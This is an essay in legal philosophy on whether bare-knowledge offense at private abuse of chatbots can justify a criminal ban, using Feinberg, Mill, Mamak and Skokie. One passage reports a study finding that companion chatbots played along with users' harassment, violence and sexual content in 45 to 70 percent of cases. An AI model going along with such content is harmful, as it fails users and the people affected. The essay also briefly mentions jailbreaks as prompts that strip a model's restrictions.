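# Offense at the Bare Knowledge of Chatbot Abuse, and Whether It Can Justify a Ban

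## Private abuse of chatbots and the reasons for making conduct a crime

Chatbot abuse means insults, threats, degradation or acted-out cruelty that a user directs at a conversational AI system. The term does not imply that the system suffers. In January 2022 a man told a reporter for the news site Futurism that he berated the companion he had created on Replika whenever it tried to "speak up", and that he kept this up for hours. Replika is a smartphone app whose chatbots act as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. The article, *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (Bardhan, 2022), leaves him unnamed at his request.

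Suppose a man abuses a chatbot in private, where nobody else hears him. The software cannot be hurt, and he treats the people around him no worse afterwards. Many people would still be appalled that he does this, even if they never saw a word of it. The question is whether their reaction can justify a law against what he did. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that serious offense to other people can be a good reason for a criminal law even where the conduct harms no one, but his argument works best where somebody has to witness the conduct. Here people are offended merely by knowing or believing that the conduct occurs (bare-knowledge offense). A law based on this kind of offense may turn out to punish people for immorality alone, which Feinberg thought no law should do.

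### How common the abuse is

People were abusing chatbots before today's systems existed. De Angeli and Carpenter examined the logs of Jabberwacky, an early entertainment chatbot, and found that about 10 percent of the words people typed related to insulting or offensive language. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023), which cites their figure, adds that people behave better under experimental conditions and may not when they think no one is looking. Laboratory sessions are therefore a poor guide to how people treat chatbots in private.

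*ConvAbuse* (2021) is a data set of 6,837 examples from conversations with AI systems, each rated by at least three annotators. The share that counts as abusive depends on how strict the standard is. In 27 percent of the examples, at least one annotator found abuse, while 20 percent of all individual ratings fell in the abusive range. Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40 percent of the abuse, followed by sexism at 19 percent and attacks on the system's intelligence at 12 percent.

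Strait et al. (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, picked 40 Twitter users who had written to robots' accounts and coded 50 tweets by each of them. Among users who had abused the robots, 15 percent of general tweets were abusive, against 3 percent for the others. The sample is small, and the result could equally mean that hostile people are also hostile to machines or that abusing machines makes people more hostile.

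Reports about Replika in 2022 brought the subject to wide public attention. Bardhan found Reddit users who boasted of calling their chatbots gendered slurs and acting out violence against them. One described a routine of insulting the chatbot, apologizing the next day and going back to "the nice talks". *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) described another user who pretended to hit his chatbot and pull its hair, then begged its forgiveness. These accounts show that the abuse happens, but not how often. Bardhan notes that most of the Replika conversations people post are affectionate, that moderators delete the worst of the rest, and that many abusive users surely never post.

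The newest count comes from Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* They ran two automatic detectors over 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. One was a list of word patterns for hostility toward the assistant. The other was the moderation labels that came with the data, which mark toxic content whoever its target is. Between them, the detectors flagged 4.96 percent of users' messages, but most of those flags had little to do with abuse of the assistant. Of the messages that only the moderation labels marked as harassment, about 8 percent attacked the assistant; in most of the others, the user was asking the model to write something toxic. Zeng and colleagues started from a narrower set of flags, corrected for false positives, and estimated 0.90 percent of messages. This is still too high a figure for chatbot abuse as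 defined above, because about half of what the word list correctly caught was sexual solicitation or coercion, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to make a model drop its restrictions.

The estimate could also be too low. A human reader checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that should have counted. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but the detectors may miss a good deal of hostility because of how it is worded. The conversations also date from April to August 2023 and come from a site where visitors test and compare models, so the rate can't be applied to people using a companion app at home.

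Jailbreaks cluster in a user's first message, but flagged insults and threats become more common as a conversation goes on, rising from 0.84 percent of first messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth ones. Users were also hostile after 3.16 percent of the assistants' apologies, compared with 1.66 percent of their other replies. Much of this hostility looks like irritation with a tool that keeps failing, which is very different from the Replika user's hours of degradation.

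*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) comes closer to his case, because it covers dialogues with companion chatbots. Users started the harassment, violence or sexual content far more often than chatbots did, and the chatbots played along in 45 to 70 percent of cases and rarely refused. The study sorts the chatbots' replies into five types under a separate scheme, but it measures users' harmful content with OpenAI's moderation classifier, the same kind of label that Zeng and colleagues found mostly catches toxic content aimed at something other than the chatbot. Its figures are better evidence that companion chatbots go along with users' harmful content than of how often users abuse them.

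### Anthropic's rule and the "torture chamber"

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced that two of its Claude models could now end conversations in its consumer chat apps when users were persistently harmful or abusive. The announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), gives the models' possible welfare as the main reason. Anthropic said it was "highly uncertain" about whether its models have moral status, and presented the feature as an easy precaution in case they do. It also cited pre-release tests in which Claude Opus 4 showed "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content and tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it.

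The feature is mild. Claude may use it only when the user asks for it, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude may never use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8 and in force since November 12, extended the company's terms to abusive behavior toward its models. The *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company means extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes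 that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users for this. The policy's general terms let the company suspend or end anyone's access for a violation, but SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that ending the conversation will remain the "primary enforcement mechanism".

Assistants from different companies respond to abuse differently. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants a harmless task from a user whose messages escalated over five turns from a neutral request to sustained abuse. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the exchange over without offering to resume in 24 of 48 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 15. Claude Fable 5 never did so; in 42 of 48 it stepped back but left open the possibility of resuming. Grok 4.5 continued with substantive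 work in 44. The test covers only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether any app would have closed the chat.

Public reaction to such conduct can be much stronger than Anthropic's clause. In late September 2026 someone posted an "AI torture chamber" on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the project as letting users interact with small open models while an added signal pushed the models toward pain-related language. *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that critics demanded that GitHub take it down and that some sent death threats. SmarterArticles reports that GitHub told a newspaper it had not removed the content, though it did add a warning.

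This is only partly a case of bare-knowledge offense, because the project's creator had published samples of the output and many critics had read them. But anyone could have avoided the samples by not looking, and the critics wanted the project stopped rather than better hidden. People could also condemn it without believing that the models suffered. Hawking (2026), in *‘Torturing’ LLMs Is Not Real*, dismisses the idea that the models were in pain but still concludes that doing this probably makes you a bad person.

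Whether chatbots can suffer is unsettled. In *Do Chatbots Have Rights?*, published in Psychiatric Times, psychiatry professors Frances and Ruffalo write that there is no evidence that present systems are conscious or can suffer, and no test that could tell real experience from very good mimicry. If chatbots did turn out to suffer, abusing them would have a victim, and the case for a law would be quite different. The problem for a theory of criminal law is harder if they do not suffer.

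### Four reasons for a criminal law

Philosophers of law usually sort the possible justifications for a criminal prohibition into four kinds. The definitions in the table follow Feinberg's, and the last three columns give the positions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* attributes to three writers who all wanted to limit the criminal law.

| Reason for the law | What it appeals to | Example | Mill | Hart | Feinberg |
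|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others (harm principle) | The law would prevent harm to people other than the actor | A law against assault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offense to others (offense principle) | The law would prevent serious offense to people other than the actor, even where no one comes to harm | A law against sex in a public park | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Harm to self (legal paternalism) | The law would prevent harm to the actor | A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets | No | Sometimes | No |
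| Immorality as such (legal moralism) | The conduct is immoral, even if it harms and offends no one | A law against a sexual act that consenting adults keep secret | No | No | No |

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He did not accept offense as a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with an example that fits the Replika user's case: the state oversteps its limits if it stops one person's conduct to spare another the offense of knowing about it.

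The modern debate over criminalizing private conduct began in 1957, when a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. The Wolfenden Report based this on the general claim that some of what people do in private, right or wrong, is "not the law's business". The committee reasoned that even if such acts were wrong, that alone was not a sufficient reason to send anyone to prison for them.

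Patrick Devlin, an English judge, rejected the general claim. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so the law may protect it in private as well as in public. H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher, answered Devlin with a modified version of Mill's position that left some room for laws against offense and laws that protect people from themselves.

Feinberg defended Mill's side in a four-volume study that began to appear in 1984, but he loosened it in two ways. Mill had called preventing harm to others the only purpose that can justify coercion, while Feinberg called it "a good reason", which other considerations may outweigh. He also accepted a second good reason, preventing offense, which he called the offense principle. By harm he meant a wrongful setback to someone's interests, so a tennis professional who loses a match has not been harmed. A law against harm must probably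 be the least burdensome means that would work as well. A law against offense must probably be necessary and probably be effective, and the seriousness of the offense must also be weighed against the reasonableness of the conduct. He rejected the other two reasons, though he objected to paternalism only when it coerces people for their own good against their real will.

If the chatbot cannot suffer, the only others the Replika user might harm are people he meets later. *Virtually Inhumane* (Fritts 2022) describes two possible effects on them. On Aristotle's view, people become cruel by practicing cruelty, so the man may be training himself to mistreat a real partner. Or he may be taking out anger on the chatbot that he would otherwise have directed at a partner. In early 2022, Taylor knew of no studies on the psychological effects, and the Twitter correlation that Strait et al. found does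 not show which account is right. If there were solid evidence that abusing chatbots leads to abusing people, the harm principle would apply and the argument about offense would be unnecessary.

Frances and Ruffalo also worry that users may grow accustomed to cruelty and contempt. That is a sensible warning to give a friend, but punishing competent adults to protect them from this is paternalism, which Mill and Feinberg both reject.

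Without evidence of harm, a defender of the ban can still appeal to the offense of people who know about the abuse or to the immorality of the act. Feinberg accepts offense as a reason for making conduct a crime but rejects immorality. Under his view, the case for the ban therefore depends largely on whether offense can be separated from immorality when nobody has seen the abuse.

All of this concerns a criminal ban on users. Anthropic's clause is a term of service. Someone who breaks it may lose a conversation or, at worst, an account, and can switch to another company's chatbot, but no one can opt out of the criminal law. A legislature could also regulate the companies instead of users, for example by requiring companion apps to stop playing along with acted-out violence. Such a rule would need its own justification, but it would not make anyone a criminal for what they typed to a machine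 in private.

People can disapprove of chatbot abuse without legislation, and a fair number already do. Taylor found a consensus on Reddit that berating the chatbots is inappropriate. But Boyd (2025), in *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, thinks that being mean to a chatbot may not matter much, and has some sympathy for the customer who crashed a fast-food chain's ordering system by ordering 18,000 waters. A person can agree with the Reddit consensus over Boyd, find the Replika user contemptible and welcome Anthropic's clause, and still deny that the state may punish that user.

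## The offense principle and the need for a witness

Simpson's *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (2018) quotes the offense principle from the first page of Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985). Under this principle, it is "always a good reason in support of a proposed criminal prohibition" that the prohibition would probably be effective in preventing "serious offense (as opposed to injury or harm)" to people other than the actor. The prohibition must also be "probably a necessary means to that end", by which Feinberg means that nothing else would work equally well without doing more damage to other values.

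"Offense" has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech, where people take offense mostly at insults and disrespect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) gives Feinberg's definition, which covers a "great miscellany" of mental states that don't hurt but that everyone dislikes, including disgust, shock, irritation, embarrassment, shame, boredom, and some kinds of anger and fear. According to Simpson, Feinberg groups them together because each one captures a person's attention. Nobody can be in one of these states without noticing it, which matters a great deal for unseen conduct. A man who loses money to a fraud he never discovers has still been harmed, but he can't be offended without feeling it.

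Feinberg adds that the actor must cause the disliked mental state wrongfully. Michael Green's Pomona College course notes, *Feinberg on Offense*, take this to mean that the conduct must violate somebody's rights, though Green admits that he doesn't understand where those rights come from. Feinberg's own requirement is weaker. According to Simester and von Hirsch's *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (2002), he holds that there is a wrong whenever someone causes an offended state in another person without justification or excuse. "Wrongfully" therefore excludes very little, and Simester and von Hirsch think a criminal law needs a more substantial wrong.

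### The ride on the bus

Feinberg argues for the offense principle by asking readers to imagine a bus ride to an important appointment. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) reproduces his 31 short stories about the unpleasant things other passengers do on the ride. In one of the mildest, the man in the next seat scratches his fingernails across a slate and refuses a polite request to stop. In another story, a couple in the seat in front have sex. In a third, angry mourners carry a coffin onto the bus, curse the dead man, rip the coffin open and smash the corpse's face with hammers.

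It is hard to say whom any of this harms. The passengers get off at their stop with their health, money and prospects intact, and their disgust fades. The corpse feels nothing. Anyone who accepts only the harm principle therefore seems committed to the view that the law must not interfere with the mourners, which Feinberg expects most readers to find unacceptable. He argues this way throughout the book. The political scientist Stanley Brubaker, who reviewed it in 1986, calls this a method of coherence, in which Feinberg shows readers that rejecting his principle would force them to give up other judgments they strongly want to keep.

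Some liberals, whom Simpson calls "hard-nosed", are not persuaded. As Simpson describes their view, a free and diverse society always produces friction, and the law has no business protecting people from the resulting feelings. A hard-nosed liberal could also try to find a harm on the bus, for instance if a passenger is too upset to do well at the appointment. That might work for the mourners, but it is a strained explanation of why the couple should stop, because most people would want them to stop even if every passenger's day went well afterward.

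Feinberg came to the principle with some reluctance. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973), he pointed out that people take real offense at harmless and even useful activities, and that widespread prejudice can make innocent conduct seem repellent. He therefore asked for a reaction that one could expect from almost anyone chosen at random from the whole nation, regardless of sect, race, age or sex.

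In *On Giving and Taking Offence*, McTernan (2024) raises a different objection, that Feinberg's account misses the distinct feel of being offended. McTernan connects offense with affronts to a person's social standing. On that narrower view, a woman who reads a transcript full of sexist slurs may well be offended, but a passenger who feels sick watching the hammering is only disgusted. Feinberg's wider definition counts both reactions as offense, so it gives more support to a ban on chatbot abuse.

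The story of the mourners comes closest to chatbot abuse. The mourners attack something that has a human form and can't be hurt, and onlookers are still appalled. But those onlookers are sitting next to the attack, while the people this report considers are offended just by knowing that chatbot abuse happens.

### The balancing test

Several of the bus stories plainly shouldn't lead to an arrest. One passenger wears a clashing orange and crimson shirt, and two others hold a conversation so inane and loud that nobody nearby can concentrate. To separate these from the mourners, Feinberg borrows from the law of private nuisance, which deals with noise and smells between neighbors. A court weighs how bad the nuisance is against how useful the activity is, and Feinberg similarly weighs the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct.

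The seriousness of an offense depends first on its magnitude, meaning how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people would feel it, whatever their reasons. If nearly everyone predictably feels intense offense and the conduct has hardly any value, Feinberg would support a prohibition even when the sensibilities it protects are unreasonable. A legislator can therefore count disgust at chatbot abuse without first settling whether it makes sense to be disgusted on behalf of a machine. The same rule would let a legislator count disgust at an interracial couple if enough people felt it, and Feinberg has to rely on the other factors to rule out a ban in that case.

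The next factor is reasonable avoidability. People have no right to the state's protection from an experience they can escape without unreasonable effort or inconvenience. Passengers could escape a naked man by leaving the bus, but that is too much to ask of people who have somewhere to be. People who dislike pornography can easily avoid it by staying out of the adult cinema.

Unlike avoidability, which depends on whether people could have stayed away, voluntary exposure depends on whether they knowingly chose to come. *The Idea of the Obscene* (1979), a lecture by Feinberg, describes how thousands of New Yorkers queued for hours in 1974 to see the horror film *The Exorcist*, and dozens of them vomited or fainted during the showings. Feinberg uses the example to explain thrill-seeking, but it also illustrates voluntary exposure. The viewers' reactions were as intense as anything on the bus,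 but they had come for that experience, so their distress is no argument for banning the film.

Feinberg weighs the offense against the conduct's importance to the actor and its usefulness to other people. Conduct central to a person's way of life counts for more than a passing whim. He follows Mill in giving free expression a social value of its own, which is a reason to tolerate an offensive opinion that doesn't apply to an offensive smell.

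Just as it matters whether witnesses can avoid the conduct, it matters whether the people causing offense could do it at another place or time. If the couple on the bus can easily go home, asking them to do so burdens them little. Locality is about what people expect of the place where the conduct happens. As Simester and von Hirsch point out, nudity on a nudist beach is different from nudity on a bus, even if it would upset some people equally in both. Motive also matters, because a person who acts out of spite or malice has a weaker claim than one who offends by accident. The man with the slate, who carries on after a neighbor has asked him to stop, is at least inconsiderate and quite possibly malicious.

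Feinberg gives no formula for weighing these factors, but he starts from a general presumption in favor of liberty, so a close result means no prohibition. According to Green's notes, the penalties should also be light, on the scale of a parking ticket. The principle could therefore justify only a minor penalty for even the worst conduct on the bus, which is easy to forget in a debate about "criminalizing" something.

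### Where the witness comes in

The offense principle refers to serious offense to people other than the actor, but it doesn't say that they must see or hear the conduct. Under that wording, a woman who lies awake because she has learned that strangers abuse chatbots counts as offended.

The need for a witness comes from Feinberg's explanation of why offense should matter to the law. He compares offensive acts to nuisances, calling them "unwelcome demands on one's attention" that a person has to cope with even at inconvenient moments. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Feinberg says the conduct on the bus commandeers people's attention, so that they must drop what they were doing and deal with it. The argument is liberal because the offended passenger loses a little freedom, and the law may limit the offender's freedom to protect the passenger's. An act done in private doesn't demand strangers'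 attention in this way.

Avoidability leads to the same result. In the 1973 chapter, Feinberg says that nothing oozes through the covers of an obscene book the way smell comes from garbage. When such a book sits on a shelf, he asks, "who is there to be offended?" People who want to read it presumably won't mind, and those who don't read it will have no experience to object to. A browser who opens it by mistake can close it. Feinberg concludes that the offense principle gives no ground for suppressing the book, and he also says the principle can't be stretched to cover private immorality.

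By 1985 Feinberg's position was less absolute. Simester and von Hirsch note that, on his mature view, reasonable avoidability normally weighs heavily against punishing private conduct but does not rule it out. Feinberg admits that the law could prohibit what went on behind closed doors if enough people were upset by "the very thought" of it. Simester and von Hirsch disagree and treat an audience as part of the definition of offensive conduct. Offense at the mere thought of an act, which Feinberg calls profound offense, is a difficult case for his view because people cannot avoid a thought by looking away.

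### Three cases of abuse in the open

Some chatbot abuse has an audience, and Feinberg's test then works much as he intended. In the first case below, a man on a crowded train screams obscenities at the voice assistant on his phone. In the second, a user posts a transcript in which he degrades his companion chatbot. In the third, a man kicks and beats a human-looking robot on a busy street.

| Factor | Shouting on a train | Transcript posted online | Beating a robot in the street |
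|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | High while it lasts; may frighten people | Depends on the text; mostly over when the reader stops | Probably high for many bystanders |
| Avoidability | Hard to avoid before the next stop | Easy to avoid behind a clear title, harder in a feed | People can walk on, but only after seeing it |
| Voluntary exposure | None | Common among those who open it | None |
| Importance to the actor | Slight | Slight, or moderate if he wants to discuss it | Slight |
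| Social value | Almost none | Some, as expression and as evidence | Almost none, unless it is art or protest |
| Alternative places | At home | A forum for willing readers | On private property |
| Motive | Usually anger at the device | Boasting, curiosity or a wish to shock | Amusement, anger or drink |
| Locality | Enclosed and shared | Depends on the forum's customs | Open and shared |

The train case closely resembles the 31 bus stories, and the test supports making the man stop, but it gives much less support to a law about chatbots. The other passengers are disturbed mainly by the volume, the obscenities and the fear that he may turn on one of them. They would have much the same complaint if he were screaming at his brother over the phone. A general rule about behavior in public places is enough, and some countries have one that would cover at least the swearing. In Poland, using indecent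 words in public is a petty offense that can lead to a fine of up to 1,500 zlotys or a reprimand.

The alternative-places factor also makes it harder to justify extending the ban to the home. Telling the man to stop shouting on the train is a light burden because he can go home and shout there. Banning the shouting at home too would remove the alternative that made the first rule easy to justify. Simpson observes that rules about the time and place of offensive acts are easier to defend than outright prohibitions, and this is a large part of the reason.

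The posted transcript is much closer to Feinberg's example of an offensive book. Someone who opens a thread titled "I made my Replika cry" has chosen to read it and can stop after a line. A warning like the one on the "AI torture chamber" makes such material easier to avoid without removing it. The case for a restriction is stronger when a platform pushes the text into the feeds of people who never asked for it, but the natural remedy is then a rule about labels or placement. Such posts also have some value even to people who hate them, because much of what the public knows about the abuse of companion chatbots comes from users who posted about it. Reporters could not have described these conversations if everyone had kept them secret.

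A reader shocked by a transcript of chatbot abuse would react the same way if the user had invented it, as long as the reader believed it was real. In this case the offensive act is publishing the transcript, and a ban on publishing would leave the user free to abuse the chatbot in private. Readers may still be upset that he does so, but they would then be objecting to something they can't see.

### Mamak's ban and the front door

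Legal scholars have given more attention to violence against robots in public. In *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022), the Polish legal scholar Kamil Mamak proposes a provision that reads roughly, "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." He wants to avoid the dispute over whether robots have moral status because he thinks experts are too divided on it for legislators to act soon. He bases his argument on public morality instead, starting with acts that Polish law already forbids in public, such as nudity, swearing and drinking. None of them is wrong in itself, he says, and anyone may do them at home. The law restricts them in shared places because they can make other people uncomfortable.

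Mamak then argues that violence against robots belongs on the same list. People empathize with robots that seem to be in pain, apparently even when they know that a robot has no inner life, so he doubts that educating the public would change this. He proposes to define the protected robots by their appearance. A sophisticated robot shaped like a loaf of bread would get no protection because kicking it would upset nobody. Only intentional violence would count, artistic performances would be exempt, and the penalty would be a reprimand or a fine with no criminal record, which is close to the light penalties Feinberg had in mind.

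Some evidence suggests the offense is real. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 video clips of violence and abuse against a human or a robot. They found no significant difference between viewers' moral judgments of the abuse of humans and of robots. Moral ratings don't measure distress, though, and watching a clip for a study is different from coming upon a beating in person. Mamak himself says more research is needed before any legislation, particularly on how far people would accept limits on their own behavior.

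Mamak's proposal works mostly as an offense rule, although the term "public morality" sounds like legal moralism. It protects people in the street from a sight they would find hard to bear. In a book chapter that restates the idea, Mamak says the ban would be for the sake of humans, not robots. If the fault lies in performing the act before others, then a man who beats his own robot in his own living room has committed no fault of this kind, and Mamak says outright that the law should not ban private violence. The proposal also excludes chatbots because it covers only robots with bodies, in physical places. If lawyers came to regard some online spaces as public places, the argument might cover abuse displayed there, but it still wouldn't cover a private chat.

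Mamak's comparison with nudity is imperfect. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to be naked at home, but plenty of people think it wrong to torment a life-like machine anywhere. Mamak himself cites a study of tweets about hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in the United States. The people tweeting thought the vandals morally corrupt, though most of them had presumably only read about the attack. Their reaction shows that people condemn such acts even from a distance. A rule to protect bystanders doesn't need that wider condemnation to justify it, and can't satisfy the people who feel it.

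A ban on public violence against robots might increase the number of people who condemn it from a distance. Mamak accepts that his law could change public morality and lead people to see robots as morally significant. Simpson argues against regulating offense in general on similar grounds. He distinguishes raw offense, the instant aversion to a foul smell or a gory image, from processed offense, in which a person dwells on the event. How much an incident troubles someone later depends on what they take it to mean. A woman who accidentally sees a man's genitals when his clothing slips at a sports match will probably forget it sooner than if a flasher had targeted her. Simpson thinks legal regulation tends to encourage the habit of taking offense, and so worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. He offers this as a conjecture, and nobody has tested it on robots. If he is right, a law limited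 to public violence could produce some of the outrage that people later cite in favor of a ban in the home.

### Who reads a private chat

A man chatting privately with a bot has less privacy than a man alone in his living room, because his words go to a company's computers and other people may end up reading them. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters for weeks or months, stores every exchange on its servers. A document from the Kentucky Attorney General cites a company help page for users who suspect that a human is behind the character and ask whether anyone is "spectating these chats".

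A defender of the ban could argue that people who read the chats are witnesses to private abuse, so the ordinary offense principle covers it without any appeal to offense at bare knowledge. Whether this works depends on who those people are and how they came to read the chats.

Some people read abuse as part of their job, such as the annotators of the *ConvAbuse* data set, or staff whom a company may assign to review conversations its software has flagged. These readers are witnesses, and the abuse itself offends them. But they see the chat because the company chose to have it reviewed. The user normally doesn't know they exist and isn't performing for them. They have also agreed to the work, which counts as voluntary exposure, although a reviewer who badly needs the wage has chosen less freely than someone queuing to see *The Exorcist*. If the work damages their health, that is harm rather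 than offense, and their employer should be the first to deal with it.

Feinberg's requirement of necessity is a further obstacle to a ban. A company can warn reviewers, limit their hours, hide the worst passages or show them fewer conversations. Any of these would spare them a good deal of offense, with far less burden than a criminal law that applied to every user. A user who knows about the reviewers and writes filth to upset them is a different case, because he has a malicious motive and is using the chatbot merely to reach human targets.

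Automated classifiers scan far more messages than people read, but being offended means feeling offended, and there is no reason to think that a program that sorts messages into categories feels anything. Classifiers matter here because they can send messages to human reviewers. However, few of the harassment labels in Zeng and colleagues' data pointed to attacks on the assistant, so a reviewer reading messages with that label would mostly see something other than abuse of the chatbot.

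Logs can also reach people outside the company through a leak or a sale. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and proposed to auction its users' data along with the business. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They said the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Constantin puts the number of minors with chats in the auction at 2.1 million. Officials also warned that the sale would include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). The attorneys general asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any sale of data (Law360,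 *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*).

In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The attorneys general objected to the disclosure and treated the users as the people who needed protection. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". Some of the adults' chats in the archive are surely abusive, and a new owner's employee who opened one might feel sick. But the employee would have seen it because the company sold it, perhaps against its own promise, not because the user showed it to them. Punishing the user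 for the employee's disgust would treat a breach of his privacy as evidence that he had acted in public. The same goes for a leak, where many readers will have sought out the material.

A user who types abuse to a chatbot isn't performing in public just because the chat could later be stolen or sold. One could object that everyone now knows companies store chats and sometimes lose control of them, so the user accepts the risk of an audience. But by the same reasoning, a diary would become a public performance if its author could have foreseen its theft. A law meant to prevent offense to people who read stolen or sold chats should target the theft and sale.

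The remaining candidate is the chatbot, the only party that receives every word directly. If it felt anything, the abuse itself would be the source of the offense, rather than someone's disclosure of it. On the assumption that it feels nothing, it can't be offended, whatever it writes in reply. If that assumption turned out to be false, the offense principle would still need some adjustment, because Feinberg wrote it for persons. But some of his factors, such as how easily the offense can be avoided, would carry over well. A companion chatbot that has to answer every message can't leave, while the passengers on the bus can get off at the next stop. Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation would give it a similar way out.

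## Profound offense at bare knowledge, and Feinberg's dilemma

People can avoid reading a stranger's chats, but once they know what he types to his chatbot, they can't easily forget it. In *Offense to Others*, the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–88), Feinberg argues that nuisance law, the model for his balancing test, is inadequate for what he calls profound offense. If someone mutilates a corpse behind a locked door, most people who learn of it are appalled, even though they didn't see, hear or smell anything.

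### How profound offense differs from nuisance

According to Brubaker, profound offense feels deeper than even a gross annoyance and strikes at the person, not just the person's sensibilities. People can feel it merely from knowing about the act, without perceiving it. It is also impersonal, in that people who feel it are defending a moral standard and not their own comfort. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, quotes Feinberg's remark that the outrage rests "on grounds quite independent of its effect on oneself".

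Most of Feinberg's argument rests on one further difference, which is whether the offense or the moral judgment comes first. A bus passenger objects to fingernails on a slate because the sound is horrible. If nobody minded the sound, there would be nothing wrong with making it. With profound offense, such as offense at the mutilation of a corpse, people are offended because they already think the act is wrong. They would presumably still think so if they had heard such news too often to feel anything.

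It helps to ask what would satisfy the person complaining. Each row of the table pairs a nuisance with a profound offense on a similar subject.

| Nuisance | What would end the complaint | Profound offense | Why a similar remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooling in a hospital morgue breaks down, and the smell reaches the wards | Repairing the cooling | Morgue workers secretly mutilate a body, and the public reads about it | The public never smelled or saw anything |
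| A brass band rehearses outside people's homes at six in the morning | A later start | A Nazi party plans to march in a suburb where Holocaust survivors live | Survivors would know who was marching, and why, at any hour |
| A man screams at his voice assistant, and a neighbor hears him through the wall | Soundproofing | The neighbor learns that the man types the same abuse in silence | The neighbor already hears nothing |

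Feinberg's examples of profound offense include mistreated corpses, desecrated religious icons, cannibalism and bestiality. *A Grave Offence* (Jones, 2017) describes a real case from January 2003, in which somebody covered the body of Habiba Mohammed, a Muslim woman, with rashers of bacon in a hospital morgue. A spokeswoman for a Muslim organization said that any sane person would take offense, and stressed that the dead woman was a human being as well as a Muslim. Nearly everyone who agreed with her must have learned of the act from the news.

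According to Jones, Feinberg holds that corpses have no interests, so nobody can harm them, but that they are "sacred symbols". A chatbot that can't suffer also has no interests. But Jones points out that a corpse, unlike a picture of a person, is what physically remains of that person. A typical companion chatbot isn't even a picture of anyone. *Dead Bodies as Quasi Persons* (2024) widens this difference by treating the dead as quasi-persons, whose dignity the law protects against visual, physical and sexual abuse. If that is right, people horrified by the mutilation of a corpse may be reacting to a wrong against something close to a person. Their horror would then give little support to a ban on abusing something that was never a person.

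### The planned march in Skokie

Skokie is a suburb of Chicago. In the 1970s most of its residents were Jewish, and several hundred had survived the Holocaust. In March 1977 the National Socialist Party of America announced it would hold an assembly in front of the village hall. Its leader, Frank Collin, said he had chosen Skokie to spite and offend the Jews.

Feinberg doesn't accept that the survivors could have avoided the offense simply by staying indoors that day. According to Cohen-Almagor, he acknowledges that residents could not have escaped their feelings by shopping in another town, locking their doors, drawing the curtains or using earplugs. They would still have known what was happening a few streets away, and that knowledge was a large part of what they dreaded.

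The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the swastika was abhorrent to Skokie's Jewish residents and that survivors might have strong feelings about its display. It still held that this did not justify an injunction against the Nazis' speech. The ruling settles little about Feinberg's principle, because he separates what the American Constitution allows from what a legislature may morally do.

Skokie is a strong case for taking profound offense seriously, but it involves more than bare knowledge. Collin planned a public event, aimed it at particular people and made sure they knew. If he and his followers had instead put on their uniforms in a locked basement in another state, a survivor who found out might still have been sickened, but they would not have been addressing her. Private chatbot abuse is much closer to the basement gathering than to the march.

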